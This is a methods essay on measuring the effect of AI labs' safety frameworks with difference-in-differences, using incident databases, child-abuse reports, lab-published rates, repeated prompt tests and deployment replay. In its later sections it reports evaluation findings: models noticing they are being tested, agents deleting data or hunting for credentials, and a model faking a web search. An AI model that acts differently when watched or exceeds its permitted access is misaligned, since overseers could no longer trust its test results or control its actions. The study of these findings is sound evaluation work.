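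Limits based on earlier trends can be too narrow if the comparison lab's trend suddenly changes. Suppose, unlike in the table above, that Labs A and B had both improved by 1 in every earlier period, and Lab B then improved by 3. The largest earlier departure from parallel trends is zero, and so is any multiple of it, which makes the range a single point, −5. But if Lab A would have continued its earlier trend without the policy, its rate would have fallen only to 19, and the policy's effect would be −7.

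Leavitt (2026) argues in *Beyond Pretrends* that such disagreement should be treated as a warning, and proposes using it to set the limits. The two predictions here differ by 2, so allowing a departure of up to 2 in either direction gives a range from −7 to −3. A sudden improvement at Lab B could reflect something that helped every lab, such as the police arresting a group of prolific abusers. But Lab B could also have quietly copied Lab A's filters, in which case −7 would be closer to the truth.

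Ranges of this kind suit a question about one lab. Rubinstein and colleagues develop similar limits for a policy's effect in a single state. In their simulations, these limits were more reliable than estimates averaged over states with similar characteristics for determining whether a policy had raised or lowered the outcome in a particular state.

### Whether past upgrades are a fair guide

Rambachan and Roth consider M = 1 a natural benchmark when there are about as many periods before the policy as after it. They think the rule is reasonable if disturbances after the policy are likely to be about as large as earlier ones. Model upgrades partly fit this description because they recur, each can suddenly change the amount of harm, and a record of earlier upgrades shows how large their effects usually are. Rambachan and Roth's alternative rule, which limits how sharply a trend can bend, suits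 slow changes better.

Even if the next upgrade resembled the earlier ones, three earlier upgrades would be a short record. If four changes come from the same process and any order is equally likely, the last is the largest one time in four. A researcher would need 19 earlier changes to reduce that chance to one in twenty. At OpenAI's recent pace of one launch every 28 to 56 days, 19 upgrades would take about one and a half to three years. OpenAI has gone only about 16 months between changes to its framework, so a record that long would include at least one policy change.

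Older upgrades may also be weak evidence about the effects of the next one. Roth makes a similar point about studies of COVID-19 cases, where checking for parallel trends before 2019 would not be informative. A chatbot upgrade in 2023 could change how often the model gave rude or dangerous answers. An upgrade to a 2026 model that can work as an agent may also change what users ask it to do and how much damage a harmful reply can cause.

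An upgrade that triggers new safeguards is probably not typical, so it is important to consider values of M above 1. A conclusion that fails at M = 1.25 allows for little difference between the new model and its predecessors.

Past upgrades might exaggerate the next departure because labs often improve their safeguards when they release a model, even if the text of their framework stays the same, as OpenAI did with its cyber safeguards at each launch from February 2026. The earlier changes in the gap would then include the effects of those safeguards as well as of the models. If the models alone had moved the gap by at most 2, the range for M = 1 would be −7 to −3, and the breakdown value would double to 2.5. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need to know which safeguards changed at each earlier release, not just when the lab revised its policy.

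## Measuring harm with public incident data

The examples so far used exact rates of harmful replies, which outsiders cannot measure. Public incident data contain only harms that somebody noticed, wrote about and connected with an AI system. The number of records can rise while harm falls, so a researcher needs to know how an event becomes a record.

### How an event enters a database

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of news stories, court filings and other documents about harm involving AI. Anyone can submit a document, and editors decide what to do with it. Companies know most about their own failures but rarely contribute. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), who founded the database, attributes this to legal liability, since a company's written account of a harm can become evidence against it in court.

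The current *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system, but they do not rule on whether the allegation is true.

Many events that a safety researcher would call failures do not count as incidents. A false or offensive chatbot reply is not an incident unless it has a consequence, such as a user relying on it or suffering psychological injury. If a built-in safeguard stops a dangerous event, editors usually do not record it, even as a near harm. Lab A could therefore halve its harmful replies without changing its number of incidents, if nobody would have acted on the replies it prevented.

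Editors add a second article or a later lawsuit about the same event to the existing record. They can also treat a whole campaign as one incident, and under the guide, they should not create a record for every post or target. The incident count therefore does not reflect scale. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), a report for TIME magazine, cites an estimate that xAI's Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour after an update in late December 2025. Halving that rate would have prevented about 80,000 images a day but might not have lowered the incident count.

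Editors at the AI Incident Database date an incident to the day the harm occurred if they can establish it, which suits a before-and-after comparison. But some incidents enter the database long after they happen. In September 2026, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* listed among the newest entries a knife attack in Zurich that took place on 1 October 2024. The attacker had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan it. Recent incidents have had less time to be added, so the months after a policy tend to look safer than the months before. A researcher can reduce this bias by counting, in every period, only incidents that entered the database within a fixed time of the event, such as six months.

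Editors name a developer only if a source does. Booth found that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. Atherton, one of the editors, told Booth that when a scam circulates on Facebook, the coverage implicates Meta but does not identify the scammers' tool. Attribution is missing more often for cyberattacks. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public list of attacks in which the attackers used or probably used AI, names the model in only 119 (41%) of its 289 entries from January 2023 to mid-November 2026.

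The share of incidents with an unknown developer could also fall without anyone identifying more developers. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to replace "Unknown" labels with a general class, such as "generative AI developers", or to leave the name out. They also warn that merging duplicate company names can change a company's total even without new incidents.

The newest record in September 2026 was number 1697, a rough indication of the database's size. Booth reports that incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. Atherton attributes part of the rise to closer media scrutiny.

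The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a more automated record. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could have) and events that are neither. The monitor is likely to treat articles that appear more than four days after an event as a separate event, so it could count a long-running scandal at a famous lab several times. The same page gives the monitor's average as around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

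The OECD changed its classification method in November 2024, a month after version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect. It is reclassifying older events with the new method, but until it finishes, a study of that policy version would compare counts from two different methods. The OECD describes its monitor as tracking "media discourse". It adds that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news, so a researcher could find a rise or a fall in the same data, depending on whether they use the count or the share.

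### From harms to reports

The number of reports that a database holds about one lab is the product of four factors:

reports = usage × harm per use × probability of being reported × probability of being attributed to the right lab

A safety policy is supposed to lower harm per use, but the policy, a model upgrade and press attention can each change the other factors too.

| Factor | Safety policy | Model upgrade | Press attention |
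|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | Refusals and bans send some users elsewhere | A better model attracts users and new kinds of use | Publicity attracts or deters users |
| Harm per use | Falls if the safeguards work | Can rise or fall | Coverage of a jailbreak can teach others to use it |
| Probability of being reported | Rises if the lab monitors more and publishes what it finds | Rises if the new model's failures are more newsworthy | Rises as more journalists look for cases |
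| Probability of being attributed | Rises if the lab traces misuse to its own model | Can fall if the model's output is harder to recognise | Rises for labs that reporters already know |

Suppose Lab A's system causes 100 harms a year, the press reports 10% of them, and every report names the right lab. The database then gains 10 reports a year. After the policy, harms fall to 80 a year but the reported share rises to 15%, so the database gains 12. Reports have risen by 20% even though harm has fallen by 20%. A rise in the reported share to 12.5% would be enough to hide the improvement, because 12.5% of 80 is also 10.

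Changes in attribution can make the error larger. If reports named Lab A in 6 of its 10 cases (60%) before the policy and 9 of its 12 cases (75%) afterwards, the number of reports against it would rise by 50%, even though its cases rose by only 20%.

A comparison lab helps if press attention changes by the same proportion at both labs. Suppose Lab B causes 100 harms in both years and the share reported also rises from 10% to 15%, so its reports increase from 10 to 15. Without the policy, Lab A's reports would also have increased from 10 to 15, so its 12 reports correctly indicate a 20% reduction in harm. If press attention increases only for Lab A, Lab B's reports stay at 10 and the policy appears to have increased harm by 20%.

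Attention is quite likely to shift towards the lab that adopts a framework, because the framework can itself lead to disclosures. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that it had intercepted a large cyberattack that used its coding assistant. A lab that did not look for such attacks would have had nothing to disclose, and would have looked safer in the data.

Better reporting inflates incident counts less in industries that already report nearly everything. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States are reported to the aviation regulator, so perfect reporting would raise that count by only about a tenth. If the press covers 10% of AI harms, better reporting could raise the count tenfold even if the number of harms stayed the same. The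 actual share for AI is unknown, though Atherton calls global coverage "a fraction" of what people experience.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* proposes dividing reports by usage, which removes only the first factor. The result still depends on the reporting and attribution probabilities, so a researcher who cannot measure them has to assume they changed equally at both labs.

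### Reports of child abuse material

The reports that AI companies send to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) avoid the problem of attribution, since each company reports what it finds on its own services. US law requires companies to report to NCMEC's CyberTipline suspected child sexual abuse material they become aware of. OpenAI publishes its totals every six months. *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (Varner, WIRED, 2025) gives the figures for 2024, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives those for 2025 and 2026.

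| Period | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content reported |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

Reports rose 79-fold between the first two periods. ChatGPT had about four times as many weekly users in August 2025 as a year earlier, which explains only a small part of the increase. The number of reports per piece of content also rose, from 0.3 to 1, which adds a factor of about 3.5. The remaining factor is a nearly sixfold rise in the content reported per user (4 × 3.5 × 5.7 is about 79).

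OpenAI told WIRED that the increase came from its expanded capacity to review and act on reports, and from more of its products accepting image uploads. The first change made OpenAI more likely to find and report abuse, and the second gave users a new way to commit it, but the published totals do not separate these effects. Users may also have become more abusive.

More reports can be a sign of better protection. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* says the company reports requests for child abuse material as well as uploads of it, and bans the accounts involved. A request that ChatGPT refused could therefore add to the total just as a successful one would. Reports increased 134-fold between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, so a naive before-and-after comparison would attribute the increase to that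 revision, even though the framework does not address child abuse material.

Choosing a comparison company would not have solved the problem. NCMEC's count of reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI division sent about 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. These concerned images and videos from the public web that Amazon had scanned and removed before training its models, so they did not measure how a deployed system behaved. After human review, Amazon retracted 99.6% of these reports as false alarms, leaving 4,376 confirmed cases.

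The reporting form has a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies tick for AI-made images, for text requests and for old images found in training data. According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, this is partly why many readers spent months mistaking the early Amazon figures for evidence of large numbers of AI-made abuse images. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) notes that even without Amazon's submissions, more than 133,000 of the 2025 reports did not contain enough information for NCMEC to tell how anyone had used AI.

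These reports would be more useful for difference-in-differences if companies also published what each detection tool found and when they changed each tool. A researcher could then follow a category that the same tool monitored throughout, and exclude products that began accepting images partway through.

### Harms that frameworks cover and harms that databases record

Safety frameworks target rare catastrophes, but incident databases mostly contain more ordinary harms. According to Booth, deepfake videos alone have accounted for more incidents since 2023 than self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. The five newest entries on the AI Incident Database's home page in September 2026 all fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. They covered two police officers who tracked women with licence-plate readers, a medical transcription tool that invented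 drug use, a man accused of making fake sexual images of a former neighbour, and the Zurich knife attack, which seriously injured three children.

Suppose a framework works as intended and cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1% a year. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would rise from 82% to 90%, so a researcher would most likely be comparing zero catastrophes with zero. Finding no effect on fraud or deepfakes would be even less informative, because most frameworks do not try to reduce them.

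Defenders of incident counts could reply that counts of common harms indicate a lab's general diligence. A lab that guards carefully against biological weapons may also be better at stopping fraud, and some safeguards, such as monitoring and account bans, can help with both.

But a correlation between careful labs and low rates of fraud would not be enough, because difference-in-differences subtracts permanent differences between labs. Common harms would have to fall when a framework makes a particular lab more careful, and there is reason to doubt this. Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers target only help with weapons, so they have no direct effect on scams. Fraud could even increase if a lab moved staff from fraud prevention to biosecurity to meet its framework.

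xAI revised its framework on 30 December 2025, around the time the Grok update led to a surge in sexualised images of women and minors. A study that used such images as a proxy for diligence would find a sharp drop in diligence around the revision, even though a product update caused the surge. xAI later restricted image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Booth describes these steps as a response to the public uproar.

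The episode could also support the proxy, since a lab that is careless about images is probably careless about weapons too. That may be true of xAI, but no public measure of its catastrophic risk exists to test the claim. A fall in common harms after a lab adopted a framework would be weak evidence that the lab had become more careful in general, and the lack of a fall would be even weaker evidence that the framework had failed.

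Cyberattacks are a better proxy because several frameworks cover them and they happen often enough to count. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. Attacks that AI reportedly carried out in part itself are closer to what the frameworks are meant to prevent, and the list has none for 2024 and 79 for 2026. But it includes only incidents that were made public, and some of its sources are AI developers' own investigations, so a lab could raise its own total by improving its monitoring.

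Selecting only the most serious incidents would bring the data closer to the harms that the frameworks target. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* describes a tracker that uses a language model to rate each record in the AI Incident Database on 13 types of harm, using a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. The ratings depend on news reports of uneven quality, and restricting a study to the top levels would leave very few cases per lab.

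### What labs must report by law

Some jurisdictions now require labs to report harms that are much closer to the ones their safety frameworks cover. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, developers of the most capable models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. They must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include catastrophic harm, loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its own developer.

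The individual reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office is to publish yearly summaries from 2027, but these will be anonymised and will combine the reports. In the equation, the probability that an outsider can attribute a report to the right lab is therefore close to zero. The summaries may show whether serious incidents are becoming more common across the industry, but they cannot provide separate figures for Lab A and Lab B.

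The European Union's AI Act also requires reports of "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious damage to health and major disruption of critical infrastructure. Wei and Heim describe the Article 73 duty to report to national regulators, which applies to high-risk AI systems. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the European Commission's AI Office under a separate article. The Act does not require the authorities to publish individual reports. New York and Illinois have also passed laws that include incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

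Far more incidents may exist inside the labs than in any public record. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents at OpenAI and other companies, most with no known real-world harm. The AI Incident Database has fewer than 1,700 records in total, covering all kinds of AI systems since it began. The definitions of an incident differ too much to calculate from these numbers what share is reported publicly. Still, a rule that made even a tenth of the agent incidents public could more than double the size of the database.

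A new reporting duty can sharply increase the number of reported incidents, as it did in child protection. In 2024 the REPORT Act required online platforms to report child sex trafficking in the same way as abuse images. Platforms submitted 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, more than twelve times as many. NCMEC credits the law with revealing a more realistic number of victims and does not suggest that trafficking itself grew twelvefold.

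A law that requires two labs to disclose their incidents can bias a comparison between them if they disclosed different shares before it. Suppose Labs A and B each have 40 incidents a year, before and after the law, and that Lab A had voluntarily disclosed half of its incidents and Lab B a tenth. If both labs disclose every incident once the law takes effect, Lab A's public count rises from 20 to 40 and Lab B's from 4 to 40. Difference-in-differences would then show a drop of 16 incidents a year at Lab A relative to Lab B, although the actual number changed at neither lab.

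| | Incidents | Reports before the law | Reports after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 40 | 20 | 40 | Doubled |
| Lab B | 40 | 4 | 40 | Ten times as many |

If Lab A's reports had also risen tenfold, they would have reached 200. They rose less because Lab A had already been more open about its incidents. A researcher who attributed the difference to a policy that Lab A adopted at the same time would conclude that the policy had prevented 80% of incidents, although it had prevented none.

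The rules may also change again in response to incidents. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that California's governor ordered new safety rules in September 2026 amid alarm over "rogue AI incidents". His office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in November. If a month with unusually many incidents leads to stricter reporting, the share of incidents reported rises just as the number of incidents may be returning to normal, and the two changes can offset each other in the reported count.

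The safest approach is to start a new series on the date the reporting duty takes effect rather than join it to the old one. California's duty takes effect in January 2026, when the largest labs already had frameworks. The mandatory data will therefore not show what happened before any of these labs first adopted a framework, though they could cover the periods before and after a later revision.

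## Measuring behaviour with usage data and repeated tests

The invented example counts harmful replies per 10,000 conversations, a rate that can't be calculated from incident reports. Labs can estimate it from their own traffic. Outsiders can get partial evidence from public collections of conversations, or by sending the same prompts to a system before and after a policy date.

### Rates that labs publish

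Only the lab sees all the conversations on its product, so everyone else depends on what it releases. Some estimates in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describe users. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A safety policy could improve every reply without changing these figures.

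The other estimates describe ChatGPT's replies. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025. It estimates that replies falling short of its guidelines then became 65% to 80% less common in real traffic. It also ran the old and new models on difficult test conversations, with somewhat different results:

| Subject | Non-compliant replies on hard tests | Fall on hard tests | Estimated fall in real traffic |
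|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% to 3% | 94% | About 80% |

These falls combine the effects of several changes, because around the same time OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, sent some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. The subjects are also outside the three areas that its safety framework covers, so the figures are weak evidence about the framework. OpenAI published the percentage falls in real traffic without the underlying rates, which a researcher would need to compare ChatGPT with another lab's product.

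A later figure may not continue the series either. OpenAI warns that its definitions and methods will change, and that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. For rare events, a small change in the classifier can matter a great deal. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 replies are harmful, both before and after a lab replaces its classifier:

| | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies flagged by mistake | Published rate per 100,000 |
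|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| New classifier | 9 | 2 | 11 |

The published rate falls by 39% even though the replies are no safer. The new classifier is better in both respects, so the lab has good reason to switch. The lab could keep the rates comparable over time by also running the new classifier on stored conversations from the earlier period.

A wider definition can have the same effect. Suppose a lab tracks 1,000 conversations about severe distress and finds poor replies in 200 of them, or 20%. It then widens the definition to include 1,000 milder conversations, 40 of which have poor replies. The rate drops to 240 in 2,000, or 12%, even though no reply has changed.

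Safeguards contain classifiers too, and labs adjust them between model releases. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that the company's classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, so the company was tuning its thresholds for blocking content. After such a change, the number of blocked messages could rise even if users sent the same messages as before.

Counts of banned accounts depend on detection, just as incident reports do. If a new policy halves the number of abusers but triples the share that the lab catches, the count rises by 50%.

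### Rates from real traffic across four models

Scores from successive system cards, the documents a lab publishes with new models to describe its safety tests, are hard to combine into a longer series. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare its scores with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets change. OpenAI has also increased the categories of misaligned behaviour it tracks from 6 to 11. The main tests of replies to harmful requests run without the filters that protect the product, so a policy that only added a filter would not change those scores.

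*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, comes closer to what a difference-in-differences needs. The team used the same graders (language models that label replies) on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four successive GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026.

| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
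|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |

OpenAI did not revise its safety framework during this period, but hateful replies tripled with the launch of GPT-5.1 and halved with the launch of GPT-5.2. If OpenAI had revised the framework at either launch, a before-and-after study of the revision would have found the same change.

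The rates also changed while the model stayed the same. In the typical category, Williams and colleagues found more variation within one model's deployment than between successive models, though the largest changes came between models. Some of the variation within a deployment may reflect changes OpenAI made to the model's standing instructions. Whatever the cause, a researcher with only one rate from before a policy and one from after could easily mistake ordinary fluctuation for an effect of the policy.

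The sample excludes business customers, API use, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Someone planning serious misuse might well choose one of these options. If the share of excluded use changes, the published rate can change too.

Using these rates in a difference-in-differences would also require another lab to publish the same categories, with graders that work in the same way. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) found that organisations use different test procedures, judges and numbers of attempts. Subtraction does not always remove such differences. Suppose the true rate falls by 4 at both labs, but Lab B's classifier catches only half of all harmful replies. Lab A then reports a fall of 4 and Lab B a fall of 2, so Lab A's policy seems to have lowered the rate by 2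 when it had no effect. Comparing percentage changes would solve this problem, as long as Lab B's classifier keeps catching half.

### Public collections of conversations

Anyone can download a public collection of chats and label all of it with one classifier, which removes the problem of changing definitions. The best-known example is WildChat. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes it as 1 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a website if they agreed to the release of their anonymised chats.

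OpenAI published the first version of its framework on 18 December 2023, about eight months after the collection began and five months before it ended. But every conversation is with an OpenAI model, so without a comparison lab the data allow only a before-and-after comparison. The conversations also took place on a separately hosted site, whose filters and account rules may have differed from ChatGPT's.

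WildChat's users accepted free access in exchange for publication of their conversations, so they are unlikely to represent all users, especially those with something to hide. In Sheahan and Carroll's sample, about 67% of conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. WildChat also predates nearly all the framework versions of interest, including the ASL-3 safeguards of May 2025. It has been more useful as a source of realistic prompts for later models.

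### Sending the same prompts again

Researchers outside the labs can send a fixed set of prompts to several labs' systems at regular intervals and grade the replies. Of these sources, only this one lets them control the inputs. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) ran an early test of this kind, comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 became worse at following users' instructions, while GPT-3.5 showed no consistent change. Both models improved on some tasks and got worse on others, and the two often moved in different directions on the same task. If two models from one lab can diverge within three months, parallel trends between labs is a strong assumption.

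Some apparent change is noise, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that the 2023 study also asked the same versions twice and found that their answers differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. He recommends making this check standard and calls it a null test. A researcher compares two samples from an unchanged model to measure how large a difference can arise by chance.

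Kaplan's experiments show how a routine setting can hide the effects of training. He trained a small model on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. The study covers two small open models, only one of which could reason, so the size of the effect in commercial systems is uncertain. Still, a lab that changed its default amount of reasoning could change a model's test score without retraining it.

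*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is the largest study of test conditions. A scaffold is software that wraps a model in extra steps, such as asking a second copy to criticise the first copy's answer. Gringras tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, once directly and once in each of three scaffolds. He collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112 of them after exclusions.

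In a smaller experiment within the study, turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. On sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), GPT-5.2 scored best in one format and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The two formats also used different scoring methods, so the gap reflects the whole procedure, not just the wording.

Two of the scaffolds had little effect on average. The third, which splits a task into pieces for separate copies of the model, lowered measured safety by an average of 7.3 points, but its effect varied by model. On the same sycophancy questions, it made Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better.

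Difference-in-differences would remove a test condition's effect if that effect were the same for every model, but results like these suggest that it often differs. Even a researcher who used that scaffold throughout could get a misleading estimate if the scaffold affected Lab A's new model differently from the old one.

Gringras also measured whether models that do well on one safety benchmark do well on the others, on a scale from 0 (no consistency) to 1. The project page gives an earlier estimate of zero and says that safety rankings "reverse completely across benchmarks". The revised paper estimates 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. The data are compatible with almost no consistency or a great deal of it, so researchers should report each benchmark separately.

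Even identifying the model being tested can be hard. Gringras had to discard 2,000 responses that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, the model he was testing. A lab can also start serving a new model under an existing name. Kaplan describes tests by Kirgis and colleagues, who sent long conversations to GPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed.

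Such tests usually use an API, the interface for programmers, and ordinary users may get different responses. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis et al., 2026) lists possible reasons, including different instructions, tools and safety filters. If a policy adds filters only to the chat product, an API test will miss them. A study of the deployed system has to test the product that users see, or check that the API gives the same results.

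Choosing prompts because they produced harmful replies can make a model appear to improve when it hasn't changed. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has a 10% chance of producing a harmful reply, and a tester runs them once and keeps the 100 that do. If the tester sends those 100 to the same model again, only about 10 will produce a harmful reply, an apparent improvement of 90%. Running both models again on the chosen prompts removes this effect of chance, but the prompts may still exploit weaknesses specific to the old model. OpenAI acknowledges this for its fixed set of jailbreaks, which it designed to defeat earlier GPT models, and says those models' lower refusal rates were to be expected.

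Models can also recognise tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator whose results appear in the Astra system card, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. If awareness of being tested improves behaviour and grows with each upgrade, a repeated test will show progress that users do not experience. How often this awareness changes behaviour is disputed. Kaplan cites one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

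### When the users and requests change

A better model attracts new users and new tasks, a change that tests with fixed prompts miss. Harmful replies can then become more common even if the system handles every kind of request more safely than before. Suppose an upgrade makes Lab A's replies to both ordinary and risky requests safer, but also doubles the share of risky requests, perhaps because the new model can do more with them.

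| Per 10,000 conversations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Harmful replies to them | 8 (0.10%) | 3 (0.05%) |
| Risky requests | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Harmful replies to them | 12 (0.60%) | 20 (0.50%) |
| All harmful replies | 20 | 23 |

The overall rate rises from 20 to 23. With the old mix of requests, the new system would have given 4 harmful replies to ordinary requests and 10 to risky ones, or 14 in total. Better replies therefore lower the rate by 6, and the new mix raises it by 9. Subtracting a comparison lab's change would remove the effect of the new mix only if that lab's own mix had changed in the same way.

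Holding the mix of requests fixed requires data on each kind of request. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) applies this check to four weeks of conversations with GPT-4.1. The model asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions over that period. The decline remained when the researchers recalculated the rates using the first week's mix of user states, so a change in that mix does not explain it.

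Whether to hold the mix of requests fixed depends on what the researcher wants to know. If Lab A's policy drives away people with risky requests, the resulting change in the mix is one of the policy's benefits, and holding the mix fixed would hide it. But the upgrade may also change the mix by attracting such people, and the overall rate combines both effects.

### Replaying recorded requests

A lab can keep the mix of requests exactly the same by giving both models the same recorded requests. Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation. They take a real conversation up to one of the user's messages, delete what followed and have a new model write the next reply. Graders then label the new replies.

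Before releasing Astra, OpenAI applied the method to 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation and had both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra produce the next turn. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would have been dangerous, so another language model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor rated any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

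| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks flagged at level 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks flagged at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Reasoning that showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This figure is imprecise because there were so few flags. If the flags are independent, a rough 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 30% to 69%. Astra also remarked more often that a task might be a test, but the reduction was about 57% when OpenAI excluded cases where either model made such a remark. However, Astra searched for login credentials more often. OpenAI treats the results mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because outside customers give Codex different work.

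Replay can therefore help set limits on b, the upgrade's effect in the earlier formula, although b then includes any benefit from more careful training under the policy. To isolate the filters' effect, researchers need a different test in which they switch a safeguard on and off.

Williams and colleagues compared replay's forecasts with what happened after release. Where a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common, replay predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts predicted it in 7 of 13. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. That is good for rare behaviour, but it is larger than the combined effect of the invented policy and upgrade, which lowered Lab A's rate from 17 to 12, a factor of 1.4.

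Some errors were much larger. GPT-5.4 was 21 times more likely than predicted to use a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. For GPT-5.2, replay predicted a fall in sexual content, but the rate rose by two thirds. Across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, replay did no better than assuming no change from the previous model.

To find the source of the errors, the team also replayed GPT-5.4 on requests that users had sent to GPT-5.4 itself. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. Changes in users' requests accounted for a factor of about 2.5 at most. This is a rare direct measurement of the effect of such changes, and it implies that a rate could more than double or halve over a few months even if the model stayed the same.

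Recorded conversations cannot show how users respond to the new system. Someone who gets a refusal may rephrase the request, give up or go to another lab, but deployment simulation stops after one reply. Old requests also leave out tasks that people will attempt only once a model can do them, which is a serious gap when greater capability is the reason for new safeguards. OpenAI also says it does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The catastrophic misuse that safety frameworks target is probably much rarer than that.

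Outsiders can run a weaker version with public conversations. When OpenAI's researchers replayed WildChat instead of recent traffic, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat replays correctly identified the safer of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were much less accurate for agent-related behaviour, which hardly appears in conversations from 2023.

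Public conversations are useful because researchers can give them to every lab's models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four labs and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. Their ranking almost matched a published ranking based on Anthropic's testing tool for the 11 models that appeared in both. An OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models, but a constant bias would largely cancel in a comparison over time.

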